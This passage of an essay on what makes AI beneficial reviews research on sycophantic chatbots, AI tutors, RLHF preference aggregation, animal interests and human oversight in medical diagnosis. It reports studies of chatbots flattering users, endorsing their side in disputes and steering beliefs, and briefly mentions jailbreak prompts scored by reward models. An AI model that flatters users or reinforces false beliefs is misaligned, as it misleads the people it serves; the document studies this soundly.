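Participants preferred the approving replies, which made them less willing to repair the relationship. The replies also affected the letters that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. After a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an approving one. Participants who believed that an AI had written the reply trusted it less and rated it lower than those who believed a person had, but it influenced their view of the dispute just as much.

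The main weakness is that the live chat had no neutral chatbot for comparison. According to an earlier version of the paper under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the team told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The live chat cannot show how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral baseline is hard to create because people often took neutral replies as approval. The team had also chosen ambiguous conflicts, so nobody knew which participants had been in the wrong. Some may have been right not to apologise, and the disapproving chatbot may have led others to apologise when they had done nothing wrong.

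The imagined disputes are easier to interpret, because forum readers had already blamed the person whose part the participants played. But all three experiments measured intentions, or letters, shortly after the reply, and none followed people to see whether they apologised. Cheng and colleagues also changed a model's instructions and not its training, so *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a response to the article, goes too far in treating the results as establishing a causal link between alignment strategies and people's behaviour.

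In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ratings from real users. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, so this is partly a company's study of its own chatbot, Claude. The team looked for what it called potentially disempowering conversations, which could lead people to believe something false, adopt a value judgement that was not really their own, or act against their own values.

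A language model classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of distorting someone's beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

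To find out whether people liked such conversations, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to conversations in general, even when the transcript showed that the user had come to believe something false. But approval fell well below average when the transcript showed that users had made judgements or taken actions that conflicted with their own values. Some of these users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, regretted it at once, and come back to say "it wasn't me".

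The drop in approval is partly a product of the method, because the classifier looked for expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to praise it. The drop still suggests that ratings can reflect a harm once the user notices it. But people who hold a false belief continue to give approval because they think the belief is true.

Each thumbs up or down applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. People who leave ratings may differ from those who don't, and the classifier makes mistakes. The study is good evidence that users do not reliably mark down this kind of conversation, but weaker evidence that they prefer it.

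Sharma and colleagues also ran a test that bears more directly on training, using a rating model of the kind used in RLHF. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to lead a model to take over the user's judgement, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. They then drew larger and larger sets from these replies and picked the reply in each set that the rating model scored highest. If the rating model gave higher scores to disempowering replies, those replies should have become more common among the picks as the sets grew.

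The share of flattering replies changed little. The rating model had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, so its scores reflected more than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training on those scores would probably not make flattery much worse, but it would not remove it either. This counts against the claim that training on approval must produce flattery.

### Success with help and failure without it

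Developers can also judge a system by whether people complete their tasks with it, but a trial in Turkey shows that this measure can mislead badly. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which gave mathematics students at one high school two GPT-4 tutors. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes. Its four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the term's curriculum.

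One group practised with only textbooks and notes. A second used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third used GPT Tutor, which drew on input from teachers and, according to Knowledge at Wharton, gave hints instead of answers. The table compares both GPT groups with the group that had only textbooks and notes. It uses the practice figures that the blog Live in the Future reports.

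| | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Score in practice, with the tutor | 48% higher | 127% higher |
| Score in the exam, without the tutor | 17% lower | About the same |

Practice scores were misleading for both tools. Students using GPT Base scored higher in practice than those using a textbook, but ended up worse at mathematics. GPT Tutor greatly improved practice scores, but its students did no better in the exam than those who had no AI. Bastani and colleagues found that students had used GPT Base as a "crutch" during practice.

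This is close to the test that Guest's idea of displacement requires, because it measures what people can do once the tool is gone. It also counts against judging language models as a single class, since students lost some learning with one version of the same underlying model but not with the other. However, GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in both the teachers' input and the hints, so the trial cannot show which protected the students. It also covered only one school and a few weeks' worth of material.

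Bastani and colleagues measured students' scores, not their preferences, but their result still matters for a system that learns from what people choose. A student who is stuck on a problem often wants the answer, and a tutor trained to give students what they ask for would learn to provide it. GPT Tutor prevented most of the harm to students' scores by withholding the answer.

Two later working papers suggest that the problem may extend beyond this school, though neither is conclusive or peer-reviewed. In spring 2025, Alp Sungu, who worked on the Turkish trial, ran an experiment with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils in a chain of Turkish private schools. FutureEd reports that a draft, *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, appeared in June 2026. Sungu suspects that teachers let AI produce homework and lesson plans with very little input, and that the quality suffered. According to FutureEd,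 *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, from the same month, adds to the evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking that learning requires.

### Why informed preferences survive

These experiments are evidence against using clicks, time spent, immediate ratings or people's success at a task while they have help as measures of benefit. A developer can collect all four within minutes or days, but each can look good while something the person cares about gets worse. This is a serious problem for how developers usually build feeds and chatbots.

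It is a much smaller problem for the view that AI should serve informed preferences, because in most of these cases people lacked a fact that would probably have changed their minds. Few students would choose a tutor if they knew it would lower their exam marks. In the live chat, participants called the flattering chatbot fair or objective about as often as the disapproving one, so many approved of it while wrongly assuming it was fair. Cheng and colleagues suggest people's preferences may change once they can see the flattery.

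Two of the studies even use preferences as the better measure. Milli and colleagues judge Twitter's algorithm by what users say they want. Sharma and colleagues rely on users' later judgement when they treat regret as a sign of harm. Someone who defines benefit as satisfying considered preferences can accept both results without changing the definition.

A small addition to Cheng's experiment would test this directly. After the live chat, the researchers told participants that they had assigned the chatbot's stance in advance. Anyone repeating the experiment could ask participants to rate the chatbot again at that point. If people then rated the flattering chatbot lower, they would have corrected their first preferences once informed. If they still preferred it, critics of preferences would have a much stronger case.

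Some evidence already supports this. Users who chose their own tweets still wanted attacks on their political opponents. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that the high ratings may reflect a lasting desire to defer to someone else. If some people, after careful thought, still want a machine to make their decisions, an assistant that does so satisfies their considered preferences. Someone who thinks people live better when they run their own lives would have to say that those preferences are a poor guide to what is good for them.

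Defenders of Russell's proposal can also reply that none of these systems was built to work out what users want on reflection. Twitter's algorithm predicted engagement. Cheng and colleagues instructed one chatbot to approve and the other to disapprove. GPT Base had instructions to act as a mathematics tutor. In an assistance game, by contrast, a thumbs up is evidence about what the person wants, and the machine has to interpret it.

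Suppose Ana's assistant can either take her side in the quarrel or question her account of it. It starts by giving each reply a 50% chance of being one she would endorse on reflection, and it also has estimates of how often she gives a thumbs up.

| | Reply takes her side | Reply questions her account |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up if she would endorse the reply on reflection | 90% | 60% |
| Thumbs up if she would not | 80% | 20% |
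| Thumbs up overall | 85% | 40% |
| Chance that she would endorse it, given a thumbs up | 53% | 75% |

The last row follows from Bayes' rule. For the reply that takes her side, it is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 0.53$$

A system trained to get as many thumbs up as possible would take Ana's side, because that earns approval more than twice as often. A system that interpreted her ratings would learn almost nothing from her approval of flattery but quite a lot from her approval of a reply that questioned her.

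This is a fair defence of the theory, but it depends on the 80% in the second row. Feedback collected on the spot doesn't show how often people approve of advice they would later reject, so somebody has to go back and ask them. If the designers guess the figure wrongly, the machine will misinterpret the ratings with great confidence, which is the kind of error Carey warned about. Ana also has no exact plan for her relationship with her sister that a machine could infer, unlike AssistanceZero's users, who had a house plan.

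### A trial that would separate the views

A better experiment would train systems on different measures of benefit and then compare them on all of those measures. Researchers could begin by giving one language model to a group of volunteers who want advice about personal problems or help with learning something. They would record three things about each volunteer:

- **Approval:** the rating that the volunteer gives at the end of a conversation.
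- **Considered judgement:** what the volunteer thinks a month later, after rereading the conversation and learning how the model produced its replies and what came of the advice.
- **Later welfare:** how the volunteer is doing after six months, judged without any questions about the assistant. Measures could include mood, loneliness, an unaided test of the skill and, after a quarrel, whether the two people are on speaking terms.

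The researchers would train one copy of the model on each signal, using the same method and amount of data. They would then randomly assign new volunteers to one of the three copies or to no assistant, and take all the measures that apply to each group. The group without an assistant would fill the gap in the MIT and OpenAI trial by showing whether any of the copies was better than having no assistant.

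The trial would have to be large, because the effects on welfare may be small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

$$\frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.1^2} \approx 1{,}570$$

people in each group, or roughly 6,300 in all. They would also have to keep following people who stopped using their assistant, so that the results did not come only from satisfied users.

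| Possible result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| The copy trained on approval does as well as the others on all three measures | Immediate approval is a good enough guide in practice |
| The copy trained on considered judgement beats the approval copy on later welfare and matches the welfare copy | Informed preferences are good evidence of welfare, and a developer can use them without choosing a theory of the good life |
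| The welfare copy leaves people better off, but on reflection they prefer another copy | Considered preferences and welfare conflict, and a developer has to choose between them |
| The copy trained on considered judgement does no better than the approval copy, even on considered judgement | Reflection may be too rare or too noisy a signal to train on, whatever its merits as a definition of benefit |

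The third result would not settle which side was right, because each side would judge it by its own measure. Researchers should also report each welfare measure separately, since a combined score could hide that a copy had left people more cheerful but worse at mathematics.

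## Whose benefit counts, and how conflicting interests are combined

Any definition of beneficial AI has to specify whose gains count and what to do when they conflict. An experiment on an assistant's users can show whether the assistant benefits them, but it will miss the effects on everyone else. For example, if the assistant helps a user win a quarrel with her sister, the sister may be worse off.

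### Who counts under each definition

| Definition | Whose benefit it includes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centred | Users, others whom the system affects and, in broad versions, society | Who gives way when a user's interests conflict with someone else's |
| Welfare | Anyone whose life can go well or badly | How to weigh one life against another |
| Human-compatible | Humans, through their preferences | How to combine the preferences of several people |
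| Provably beneficial | Whoever the specification protects | Who that should be |

None of these definitions gives special standing to paying customers. In practice the payer often matters most, because a hospital chooses the pump its patients use, and a company may collect ratings only from its own customers.

Russell's approach has particular difficulty with people who are not yet born, because his machines learn about preferences from behaviour and future people have no behaviour to learn from. A machine can learn what living people want for their descendants, but the descendants may want something different.

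AI systems might also have interests one day. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell assumes that a robot, unlike a human employee, is designed so that it "has no interests of its own". If a real system felt pleasure and pain, a hedonist would have to count its welfare, while a definition that mentions only humans would not.

Even if only living humans count, the basic assistance game includes just one of them. Russell describes how to choose between several people's interests as an open problem, and as the one most directly relevant to moral philosophy and the social sciences.

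### Three people and three policies

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe share a building and let an AI system spend their maintenance fund. The fund can pay for only one of three policies. Ana struggles with the stairs, and Chloe sleeps in the evening before her night shifts.

| Policy | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Sum | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: music evenings in the hall | 3 | 3 | −5 | 1 | −5 |
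| Y: a stairlift | 9 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Z: fresh paint | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

A system that maximises the sum buys the stairlift. One that does the best it can for the worst-off person paints the building.

Majority voting gives no answer. Ana and Chloe prefer Y to X, Ana and Ben prefer X to Z, and Ben and Chloe prefer Z to Y, so each option loses to another. If the system holds two votes in a row, whoever sets the order decides the result. For example, if X faces Y first, Y wins and then loses to Z.

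The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no cleverer voting rule can fully solve this. He considered rules that turn everyone's rankings of three or more options into one ranking for the group, and set four conditions:

- The rule works whatever rankings people have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking puts it higher.
- The group ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
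- No single person always gets their way.

No rule meets all four conditions. The building example proves this for three residents if the rule must also treat all people alike and all options alike. Each pair of policies splits the residents two to one, so the rule has to settle all three pairs in the same way. The ranking runs in a circle whether the larger or the smaller side wins. The only other possibility is that every two-to-one split is a tie.

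The residents could also choose a cheaper paint, W, worth 1.5 to each of them. Ben and Chloe prefer W to the stairlift, Y, and Ana does not, so W ties with Y. Z also ties with Y, so Z and W must tie. But everyone prefers Z to W, so this tie breaks the second condition. Arrow's full proof also covers rules that treat people or options unequally.

Arrow's rules use only rankings, which don't show that Ana gains 7 points, Ben loses 2 and Chloe loses 1 if the system chooses Y over Z. The usual solution is to let the rule use the size of people's gains and losses.

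### Harsanyi's case for a sum

Harsanyi, who defended preference autonomy, gave the best-known argument for adding utilities together. His theorem of 1955 concerns choices between risky prospects. It assumes that the group's preferences obey the same axioms of rational choice as an individual's, and that the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum:

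$$W = w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + \dots + w_Nu_N$$

A rule that protects the worst-off can choose an option that everyone likes less than the alternative. Suppose the fund could instead buy something worth 9 to one resident, chosen by lot, and nothing to the other two. Each resident can expect 3 on average, so all three prefer the lottery to paint worth 2 to each of them. But two of them will certainly end up with 0, so a system that judges outcomes by the worst-off person buys the paint. A system that adds up the benefits chooses the lottery, because its total is 9 and the paint's is 6.

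The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that adding up people's benefits leaves out whether each person gets a fair chance. If a gift would be worth 9 to either Ana or Ben, and their benefits are weighted equally, giving it to Ana scores the same as tossing a coin for it. Most people would think the coin toss fairer, and they are not obviously irrational.

Harsanyi's theorem also does not specify the weights, and people's choices alone cannot determine them. Ana would make the same choices, including choices about risk, if all her numbers were a third as large. The stairlift would then total 4 and the paint about 4.7, so the system would choose the paint. Russell lists comparing different people's numbers among his unsolved problems.

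One remedy is to rescale each person's scores so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1. The stairlift then wins narrowly, by 1.86 to 1.67. But this method would give a neighbour's mild taste in paint as much weight as Ana's need to get upstairs. People usually compare such interests by looking at pain, mobility and so on. This is sensible, but it relies on evidence about welfare, so someone who wants to use only preferences has to use part of the rival view.

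### What training does when raters disagree

Developers who use RLHF rarely choose a rule for combining preferences, but their training method applies one anyway. The usual method assumes that a single score $u$ lies behind everyone's ratings, and that the probability of a rater preferring answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

$$p(a,b) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}}$$

Developers fit the scores to all the raters' comparisons at once, without recording who made each one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when raters want different things, the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda count, given unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to an alternative. Ranking by this number is equivalent to an old voting rule in which each rater gives an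 option one point for every option ranked below it.

If Ana, Ben and Chloe were the raters, each policy would get 3 points. The system would learn that the three policies are equally good, although their sums are 1, 10 and 6.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of the company's customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 point each from reading about the grants, while the rest gain 10 each. The average effect is $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$, so the information benefits users on average. But 80% of the ratings favour answers without it, so a chatbot trained on these ratings learns to leave it out.

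Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method that uses only such comparisons can always recover the average utility, however much data it has. They add that giving extreme preferences their full weight could be dangerous, since some people with extreme preferences want terrible things.

Borda counts do not reliably follow the majority either. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that they can pass over an option that beats every other one head-to-head. Suppose three raters rank three answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others, but B wins by 7 points to 6. Raters can also gain by lying. If two of A's supporters falsely rank B last, A wins by 6 points to 5.

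Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single score, so that developers can see where raters disagree. They tested this on data in which raters judged helpfulness in half the comparisons and harmlessness in the other half. On jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary scoring model gave the harmful answer the higher score 25.1% of the time. This fell to 13.4% with a model that learned spreads and scored each answer near the bottom of its spread, while accuracy at recognising helpful answers fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The method worked well here because caution was clearly the right response to disagreement. The right response would be less clear with the Pell Grants, where caution could mean either including the information or leaving it out.

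Raters may also use the same word for different things. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed instructions that 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote for an imaginary AI model. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. But some people who asked for truth wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted all sides of an argument, and some wanted to be told even unpopular things. Of those who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. Many people also attached conditions that a choice between two answers cannot record, such as what a model should do unless the user asks otherwise.

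These percentages are rough because the participants were English-speaking online workers who wrote about 40 words each, and the two people who coded a sample of the answers agreed only moderately. Still, the conflict over human-likeness is too large to be explained by how the answers were coded, and no single model can satisfy both sides.

### Protecting people whom the average leaves out

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) calculated who would gain and lose under different rules. They estimated each person's preferences from their choices, using data on kidney patients, food donations, trolley problems (dilemmas about whom to save) and chatbot answers. A person's welfare score is 0 if the system picks between two options at random, so anyone with a negative score would be better off with a random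 pick.

In the chatbot data, which covered 2,387 people, some people had negative scores whether the system maximised the sum, used ordinary RLHF or followed a third rule, which has the same average effect as picking one person at random to decide each case. Nobody can gain by lying under the third rule, but its sum was lower than the best achievable by 15.7% for kidneys, 26.0% for chatbot answers, 31.0% for food and 41.8% for trolley problems.

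Wojtowicz and colleagues then maximised the sum while keeping everyone above a floor. In Ana's building, a floor of 0 still allows the stairlift. A floor of 1 allows only the paint, which lowers the sum from 10 to 6. Giving Ben four times the weight of the others would have the same effect. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in their model, a floor always works like extra weight for the people it protects. On the chatbot data, floors removed the worst losses, but higher floors lowered the average more. A small number of people accounted for this drop.

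"Welfare" in this study means the satisfaction of estimated preferences, so the study cannot show whether anyone's life went better. The estimates also determine how much weight each person gets relative to others. People who choose more consistently get larger estimates, so a decisive rater counts for more than a hesitant one, even though someone may hesitate over a choice because it matters a great deal.

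*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) considers an earlier step, choosing whose preferences to collect. Developers can save money by having an AI model guess people's preferences, but it guesses worse for some people than for others. Ding, Gao and colleagues choose which guesses to replace with real answers. They rank the possible questions by multiplying three numbers: the expected improvement in accuracy, any priority the developer gives the group of the person being asked, and a factor that favours people whom the model represents badly. In their main setting, someone whose preferences the model represents with a score of 0.77 gets about 1.6 times the weight of someone at 0.87.

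With true answers for 20% of the comparisons, the trained model achieved 75% to 86% of the improvement that true answers for all of them would have brought, compared with 50% to 59% for the best rival method. When Ding and colleagues doubled the weight of a chosen tenth of the population, the training data represented that group 9 to 10 percentage points better, but the worst-served tenth less well.

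The choice of priorities mattered much less after training. Ding and colleagues compared four settings on two data sets, and no measure differed by more than 0.13 points between settings. The training tests used invented profiles with artificial preferences, so the study shows that the method can work but not how much real neglected groups would gain.

### Malicious and envious preferences

A sum of preferences includes cruel ones. Suppose Ben dislikes Ana so much that he loses a point for every point she gains. His scores for the three policies become 0, −9 and 0. The stairlift's total falls from 10 to 1 and the paint's total falls to 4, so the system buys the paint instead of Ana's stairlift.

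Harsanyi would not count Ben's ill will. In a 1977 essay, he excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the sum. He argued that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill between people, so it cannot require anyone to help one person hurt another. Russell cites this essay in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, where he lists evil preferences as an open problem, along with positional goods, which people value because others have less of them.

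Envy is harder to exclude than sadism because it is so common and often mild. Let $a$ be Ana's well-being and $b$ be Ben's. If Ben is malicious, his utility might be $b - ma$. If he only minds being behind her, it might be

$$b - e(a - b) = (1+e)b - ea$$

In both cases Ana's well-being counts negatively for Ben, so a machine that serves him has some reason to make her worse off. But a machine that ignored every wish to do better than others would ignore much of what people want from a race or a promotion.

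When machines rely on preferences alone, other people's preferences will often outweigh cruel ones, but not always. If 2,000 people each get 0.01 points of enjoyment from watching a stranger's humiliation, their total gain of 20 points outweighs the victim's loss of 10. Most people today probably prefer machines to ignore malice, but that preference would not protect a persecuted minority in a society where most people share the hatred.

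The philosopher Ronald Dworkin suggested a more neutral test. He distinguished preferences about one's own life from external preferences, which are about what other people get. If the system counts Ben's wish about Ana's stairs, he gets a say over her life as well as his own. Excluding all external preferences would prevent this without judging any of them good or bad. But it would also exclude kind ones, such as parents' hopes for their children.

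A designer who keeps the kind external preferences and drops the cruel ones therefore applies a moral standard that does not come from the preferences alone. This also takes judgement, because resentment can reflect a fair complaint. If Ben contributed a third of the fund and gets nothing from the stairlift, he may have good reason to object.

This matters less for Russell than it might seem, because a sum with equal weights already contains a moral judgement. Nothing about Ana's or Ben's preferences requires a machine to weigh them equally, so people have to choose the rule for combining preferences on other grounds. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that those affected negotiate the rule, and the Safeguarded AI programme is looking for bargaining methods that could help.

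### Animals and the word "human"

The philosopher Peter Singer and his colleague Tse Yip Fai think that almost everyone in AI ethics defines the beneficiaries of AI too narrowly. In *Including animals in ethics applied to AI* (2023), they report that only one of 72 statements of AI principles, the Serbian government's, discussed animals, as did only seven of more than 200 papers and books. They found far more discussion of the welfare of conscious machines, which are still hypothetical.

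AI already affects animals. *Seen but overlooked* includes the examples of sensor-controlled feeding stations on farms and self-driving cars that hit animals. Singer and Tse object to ignoring such effects because animals are sentient, and pain is bad for whoever feels it. In a paper with Hagendorff, Bossert and colleagues, they define speciesism as the belief that a difference in species alone justifies giving more weight to one species' interests. By Singer and Tse's reasoning, an AI system that packs more hens into a shed may be harmful overall even if every human involved is pleased with it.

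A machine that serves human preferences will protect animals only as far as humans care about them. Many countries have animal welfare laws, so this concern offers some protection. But suppose 100 customers each gain 1 point from cheaper eggs and lose 0.3 because they dislike hens being kept in a crowded shed. Human preferences favour the shed by 70 points, even if the hens lose 500 between them. If the customers visited the shed and their dislike rose to 1.2 points each, the total would fall to −20 and the machine would stop using the shed.

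So informed preferences might protect the hens, but only while people care how the hens are treated. The machine would treat two equally painful practices differently if one involved an animal that people find appealing and the other involved rats. The reply also depends on external preferences, so anyone who follows Dworkin in excluding those cannot use it.

A second reply adds a separate constraint to protect animals. The machine would maximise the satisfaction of human preferences as long as no animal's welfare fell below a floor, much like the floors that Wojtowicz and colleagues set for people. This is better because it protects the hens even if nobody cares about them. However, it changes Russell's proposal, in which human preferences are the machine's only objective. It also brings back a rule that someone has to write correctly in advance. If the rule is wrong, the hens can't correct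 the machine as a person could, so they depend on people to notice the mistake.

A machine that only respects a floor also has no reason to do more than the minimum. If two sheds cost the same and both meet the standard, it has reason to choose the one where the hens live better only if people prefer it. Singer and Tse's objection therefore still applies when animals' welfare is only a constraint. Answering it fully would mean counting that welfare as a benefit in its own right, and comparing a hen's gains with a person's is even harder than comparing Ana's with Ben's.

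Human-centred designers could count animals' interests without giving up much. *AI Ethics Guidelines* explains the phrase "human-centred" as a reminder that technology should serve humans and society, not just its owners. That purpose does not require excluding animals. A farmer could keep full control of an AI system, understand everything it does, and still judge it partly by how well the hens are doing.

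## Is human control part of the benefit or only a means to it?

A farmer who uses AI to run a hen shed may want control over the AI so he can correct its mistakes. He may also think that decisions about his farm should be his, even if the AI would make better ones. Definitions of beneficial AI differ over how much this second reason counts.

Human-centred researchers usually treat human control as part of what makes AI beneficial, though Shneiderman makes exceptions for devices such as airbags. In Russell's model, a machine leaves people in control because it is unsure what they want, and this reason can weaken as it learns more about their preferences. Researchers who work on guaranteed safe AI hope that proofs will let machines act where people must now check every step. People would then control the specification instead of each action.

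### The case for control in itself

Suppose Ana's kidneys are failing, and she must choose between regular dialysis and care that only relieves her symptoms. Even if a machine correctly predicts which choice would make her happier, there are reasons to let her decide.

One reason to consider human control part of the benefit is autonomy. A life someone has chosen is their own in a way that a life arranged for them is not, even if both are equally pleasant. Nussbaum includes control over one's environment in her list of basic capabilities, and she considers these capabilities good in themselves, not only for what they produce.

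Human control may also be part of the benefit because it can make someone responsible for a decision. If a machine refuses a patient dialysis and nobody can change its decision, nobody clearly owes the patient an explanation or an apology. But a doctor who signs hundreds of recommendations a day without time to check them takes the blame without real control.

Ana may also want the right to contest a decision and have someone hear her objection and answer it. People often care about this even when their objection fails. A patient who gets the right treatment can still complain that the system allowed no appeal.

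These arguments support some kinds of control better than others. Ana's choice of treatment concerns her own life, and the right choice depends partly on what she values. A kidney specialist who overrules a machine's diagnosis affects somebody else's life, and whether the diagnosis is correct doesn't depend on anyone's values, so the specialist's autonomy is a poor reason to give Ana a worse diagnosis.

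The opposing view holds that control is valuable only for its results, so people lose nothing when engineers remove an override that does more harm than good. Few would say that pilots are worse off because interlocks stop them from engaging reverse thrust in the air. This view can also explain much of the appeal of autonomy, because people usually know their own circumstances best and dislike being managed.

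Russell can accept part of the argument that control is good in itself, because people's preferences can include who decides. A machine that knew Ana perfectly would know that she wanted to choose her own treatment, and would let her. If she did not care who chose, the machine would not have that reason to leave the choice to her. Someone who thinks control is good in itself would say that she loses something whether or not she cares who chooses.

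### Adding a person to a better machine

If control is only a means, its value depends on whether people improve the results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 measurements of the effect of pairing people with AI, taken from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people using AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

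The combination fell short of the better party by 0.27 when people chose between fixed options, but was ahead by 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. That gain could have been due to chance, because only about a tenth of the measurements involved creative tasks, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

Whether the human or the AI was better alone mattered even more. Combinations beat both, by 0.46, when the human was better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. In recognising birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know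 when to trust the machine. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a human made the final decision.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 measurements from 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. Again, combinations of people and AI beat people alone, by 0.53, but fell short of the better of the two working alone, by 0.35, although only 171 measurements allowed the second comparison. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The AI's lead over people was mainly in decisions, and the two performed more alike on creative tasks.

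AI agents found and read the papers for this second analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so it may contain unnoticed errors. It also measures performance during the experiments, not what happens to people's skills afterwards. Still, its results agree with the earlier work, so the losses are hard to dismiss as a fault of old technology.

### Diagnosis by doctors and machines

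Medicine is a sharper test, because a wrong decision can kill and doctors have traditionally had the last word. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reported a trial with 50 physicians. Access to a language model barely improved their scores on written cases, and the model alone scored much higher.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) suspected that the problem was how doctors used the model. They gave 70 American doctors a version of GPT-4 instructed to assess each case independently, compare its answer with the doctor's, and summarise where they agreed and disagreed. Some doctors saw the AI's opinion first, and others gave their own first. Both groups clearly beat doctors who used ordinary reference sources.

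The most striking gap comes from a June 2026 trial in kidney medicine, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 97 doctors, mostly in France, completed 556 assessments of difficult written cases. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
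|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, as given in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* | 74% | 76% | 16 points above doctors without AI |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 85% if AI went first, 82% if second | 90% in the abstract, 87% in the results |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The AI's lead in the trial by Everett and colleagues was not statistically significant, but they estimated its score from only 30 answers, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

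In the kidney trial, doctors initially gave 178 wrong answers where GPT-5 was right. After seeing GPT-5's suggestions, they corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong. Wrong suggestions led doctors to change only one of 69 initially right answers to a wrong one. The 69 seem to include answers on which GPT-5 agreed with the doctor, so this figure may understate the danger of bad advice.

If 1,000 patients like Ana had cases similar to these, GPT-5 alone would include the right diagnosis for about 771 of them, compared with about 575 for doctors using GPT-5. Someone who values human control only for its results would therefore let GPT-5 make the diagnosis. Giving doctors the final say for its own sake would require justifying about 196 more missed diagnoses, and I doubt many patients would accept the justification.

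A better answer for the defender of control is that Ana can keep most of what she values even if the doctor can't veto the diagnosis. She can still choose her treatment, a named doctor can still be accountable for her care, and she can still ask for a review if she thinks the diagnosis is wrong.

The trial also doesn't show that hospitals should remove the veto. Bentegeac and colleagues point out that written cases give tidy information about a single diagnosis, while real records are incomplete and noisy. They cite a review of clinical studies in which language models beat people in only 33% of direct comparisons, and less often when the tasks were more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Someone who cares only about results therefore has good reason to keep doctors in charge for now.

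People can also improve a diagnosis without making the final decision. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* reports that, on more than 2,000 written cases, groups combining physicians and language models were more accurate than individual physicians, single models, and groups of only physicians or only models. This is evidence for including human judgement, but a physician whose answer is pooled with others does not control the result.

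### When a supervisor helps

Let $a$ be the machine's accuracy, $c$ the share of its errors that a supervisor corrects, and $s$ the share of its right answers that she spoils. Accuracy under supervision is

$$a(1-s) + (1-a)c$$

This is higher than $a$ only if $(1-a)c > as$. If the machine is right 77.1% of the time, the supervisor must correct errors at more than 3.4 times the rate at which she spoils right answers, and if it is right 95% of the time, at more than 19 times the rate. A supervisor whose skill stays the same can therefore improve accuracy at first but reduce it once the machine gets better. However, the formula treats all errors alike, and catching one fatal error may be worth introducing several minor ones.

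A hospital can also direct people's attention to the cases where it matters most. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* describes a Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 women. In the AI group, AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Under standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram.

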